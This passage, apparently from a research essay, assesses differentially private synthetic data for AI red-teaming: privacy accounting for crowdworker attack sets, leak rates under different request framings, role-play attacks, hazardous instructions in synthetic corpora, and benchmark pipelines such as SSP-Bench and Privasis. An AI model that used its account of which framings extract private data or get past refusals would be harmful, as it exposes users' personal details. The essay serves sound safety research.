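Without a cap, the noise is at least two and a half times the true count. A cap reduces both the noise and the count, so the noise is about half the count whether the cap is one attack or ten. Increasing the number of testers to 3,240 would reduce the noise to about 5% of the count.

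A synthetic corpus has to preserve much more information than a single count. DP fine-tuning typically needs tens of thousands of privacy units, far more than the 324 workers who contributed to Anthropic's collection. Other collections are even smaller. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes 1,364 attack conversations from 48 students in Rome.

Protecting each attack separately would allow much less noise, but a guarantee of ε = 1 per attack becomes about ε = 620 for a typical heavy contributor under the group privacy rule. The synthetic data could also make one worker's favourite template look like a popular method of attack.

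Consent is a simpler solution than DP for paid testers. Anthropic told its workers that it might publish their transcripts without names. DP is more useful for unsafe messages from ordinary users, who may number in the millions and usually have not agreed to publication.

The people named in prompts are harder to protect. Listing them as owners of the prompts that name them, as in the multi-attribution model, would help only if the company could identify them all. Ganesh and colleagues found that limiting how often each person appears is harder when a few people appear in a large share of the data.

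### Attacks that need exact wording

The phrasing of a request can decide whether an attack works. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) put invented personal details into legal and medical documents, then tried to extract them from various models using six kinds of request. On average, the models leaked the details 94% of the time when the request looked like an ordinary editing task, but 15% when it looked like a database query. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the figures were 93% and 0%.

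Some exploits depend on an exact string of words. If an exploit requires a specific sequence of 40 tokens and a generator gets each token right 90% of the time, the generator would produce the whole sequence in only about 1.5% of attempts. If only one tester found the exploit, a strict per-tester privacy guarantee would prevent the generator from reliably reaching even that accuracy.

A DP corpus is therefore likely to contain weakened copies of the most precise attacks. A developer who tests a new model on these copies might conclude that the model is safe against attacks that would succeed in their original form.

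Attacks that rely on a general idea, such as asking a model to play a malicious character, should survive better, especially if thousands of users have tried them in different words. Ganguli and colleagues found in informal tests by Anthropic staff that this attack worked on one of their models, but it isn't in the published data. The crowdworkers also never tried to get the models to write harmful code. A synthetic copy of their attacks would probably have the same gaps, because the generator would have no examples of what they missed.

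### Personal and hazardous information

DP can hide who contributed to a corpus, but it does not make the contents safe to publish. Suppose 10,000 users ask a chatbot how to make a certain poison, and many of the replies contain correct instructions. A generator trained on these conversations could reproduce the instructions even at a very low ε, because they do not depend on any one user. It might also have learned them from public text before it saw any private data. In either case, publishing the instructions would not violate the privacy guarantee.

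Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, recommend sharing synthetic data about online harms only with trusted people who have a legitimate need for it. They worry that others could use it to produce more harmful content. In one case they cite, a researcher trained a model on posts from 4chan, a lightly moderated forum with a lot of racist abuse. The model then wrote about 15,000 posts there in a day, as vile as the originals. Johansson and colleagues also note that few online safety projects benefit from the privacy of synthetic data, because privacy isn't the only reason for restricting access.

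Anthropic weighed the same risk when it published real attacks. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that people could use the data to train harmful models or find weaknesses in deployed ones. They decided the benefit to research was greater, but regretted having to make the decision largely on their own.

Experts working only from the synthetic text can remove dangerous instructions without weakening the privacy guarantee. But the company must decide separately who should receive the remaining text, and ε doesn't inform that decision.

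### Prompts written without private records

Developers can also generate attacks without using anyone's private messages. SSP-Bench does this for its safety tests:

1. Software retrieves reports from a public database of incidents involving AI.
2. A language model writes new harmful requests based on the incidents, and rewords some of them without changing their intent.
3. Automatic checks remove requests that are off-topic, badly written or not clearly harmful.
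4. A few small models answer the remaining requests, and their results guide the next round of writing.
5. The software selects a final set, favouring requests that some models refuse and others answer.

Models handled between 52% and 99% of these requests safely, and three separate runs of the process ranked the models in nearly the same order. Developers can keep generating new prompts, so models have less chance to memorise the test.

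But the results don't show how often a model would fail in real use, because step 5 is designed to favour prompts on which models disagree. The public database also covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A new kind of misuse might appear in a company's private logs months before it appears in the database.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, basing questions about medical advice and self-harm on published research. Models failed on these questions up to five times as often as on questions written by people. The questions are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but a high failure rate isn't evidence that real users ask them. The researchers also warn that generic synthetic characters often reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes.

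Developers can train a safety classifier on a mixture of sources. The training data for *WildGuard* (2024), a tool that detects harmful prompts, includes human-written prompts, some of them from Anthropic's published attacks, and model-written requests disguised with tactics from real use. A company considering DP synthesis should check whether its private records improve on a mixture like this. Google's account of its classifier doesn't include this comparison.

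### Invented private records

Some red-team tests need realistic private documents, for example to check whether an AI assistant reveals a user's medical history to the wrong person. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used language models to invent 1.4 million medical, legal, financial and personal records. They started each record with a first name from a US government list, then had a model invent a person, a type of document and a situation. The model wrote a draft and revised it up to three times, keeping changes that made it more specific and realistic without making the collection repetitive.

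Kim and colleagues checked whether the invented people matched real ones. In a sample of 100, the search found real people with the same names as eight of them, but the other details didn't match. A larger automated check of 1,000 profiles found no real people either. The records also look convincing individually. Reviewers who didn't know the source judged 113 of 128 invented records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 documents written by people.

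The collection as a whole is much less realistic. Ages, income levels and blood types are evenly distributed, although some blood types are far more common than others in real populations. About 95% of the people live outside the United States or have another nationality, even though the list of names is American. Kim and colleagues also report that their health records are much more varied than the real hospital notes in MIMIC-III, with an average similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.65. They present this variety as a strength, and it is useful for training software to recognise many kinds of personal detail. But real hospital notes are repetitive, so the records would mislead a developer who wants to know what a hospital's notes are like.

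These distortions matter little for a leak test, because the tester knows which details are in each document and can search the model's replies for them. A leak also harms nobody. Neither a DP corpus nor real records would be clearly better for this purpose.

### Which safety work suits DP synthesis

DP synthesis is most useful when a company has unsafe messages from very many users and wants to learn what the messages have in common, for example to train a classifier. The classifier needs many examples of each common type of unsafe content, and it doesn't matter much whether any particular example would work as an attack. The classifier will probably be weakest on rare types, so the company should add examples of those written by experts.

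The same is true of mapping common misuse. A company could publish noisy counts of how many users attempt each kind of misuse, and outside developers could then write test prompts in the same proportions. This would make their test sets more realistic, and the company would not have to release any conversations.

DP synthesis is unsuitable for reproducing a particular exploit, because the developer who has to fix it needs the exact text. A single prompt is easy to edit carefully by hand, unlike a million conversations, so the company that finds the exploit can remove any personal details, check that the prompt still works, and send it confidentially to the affected developer.
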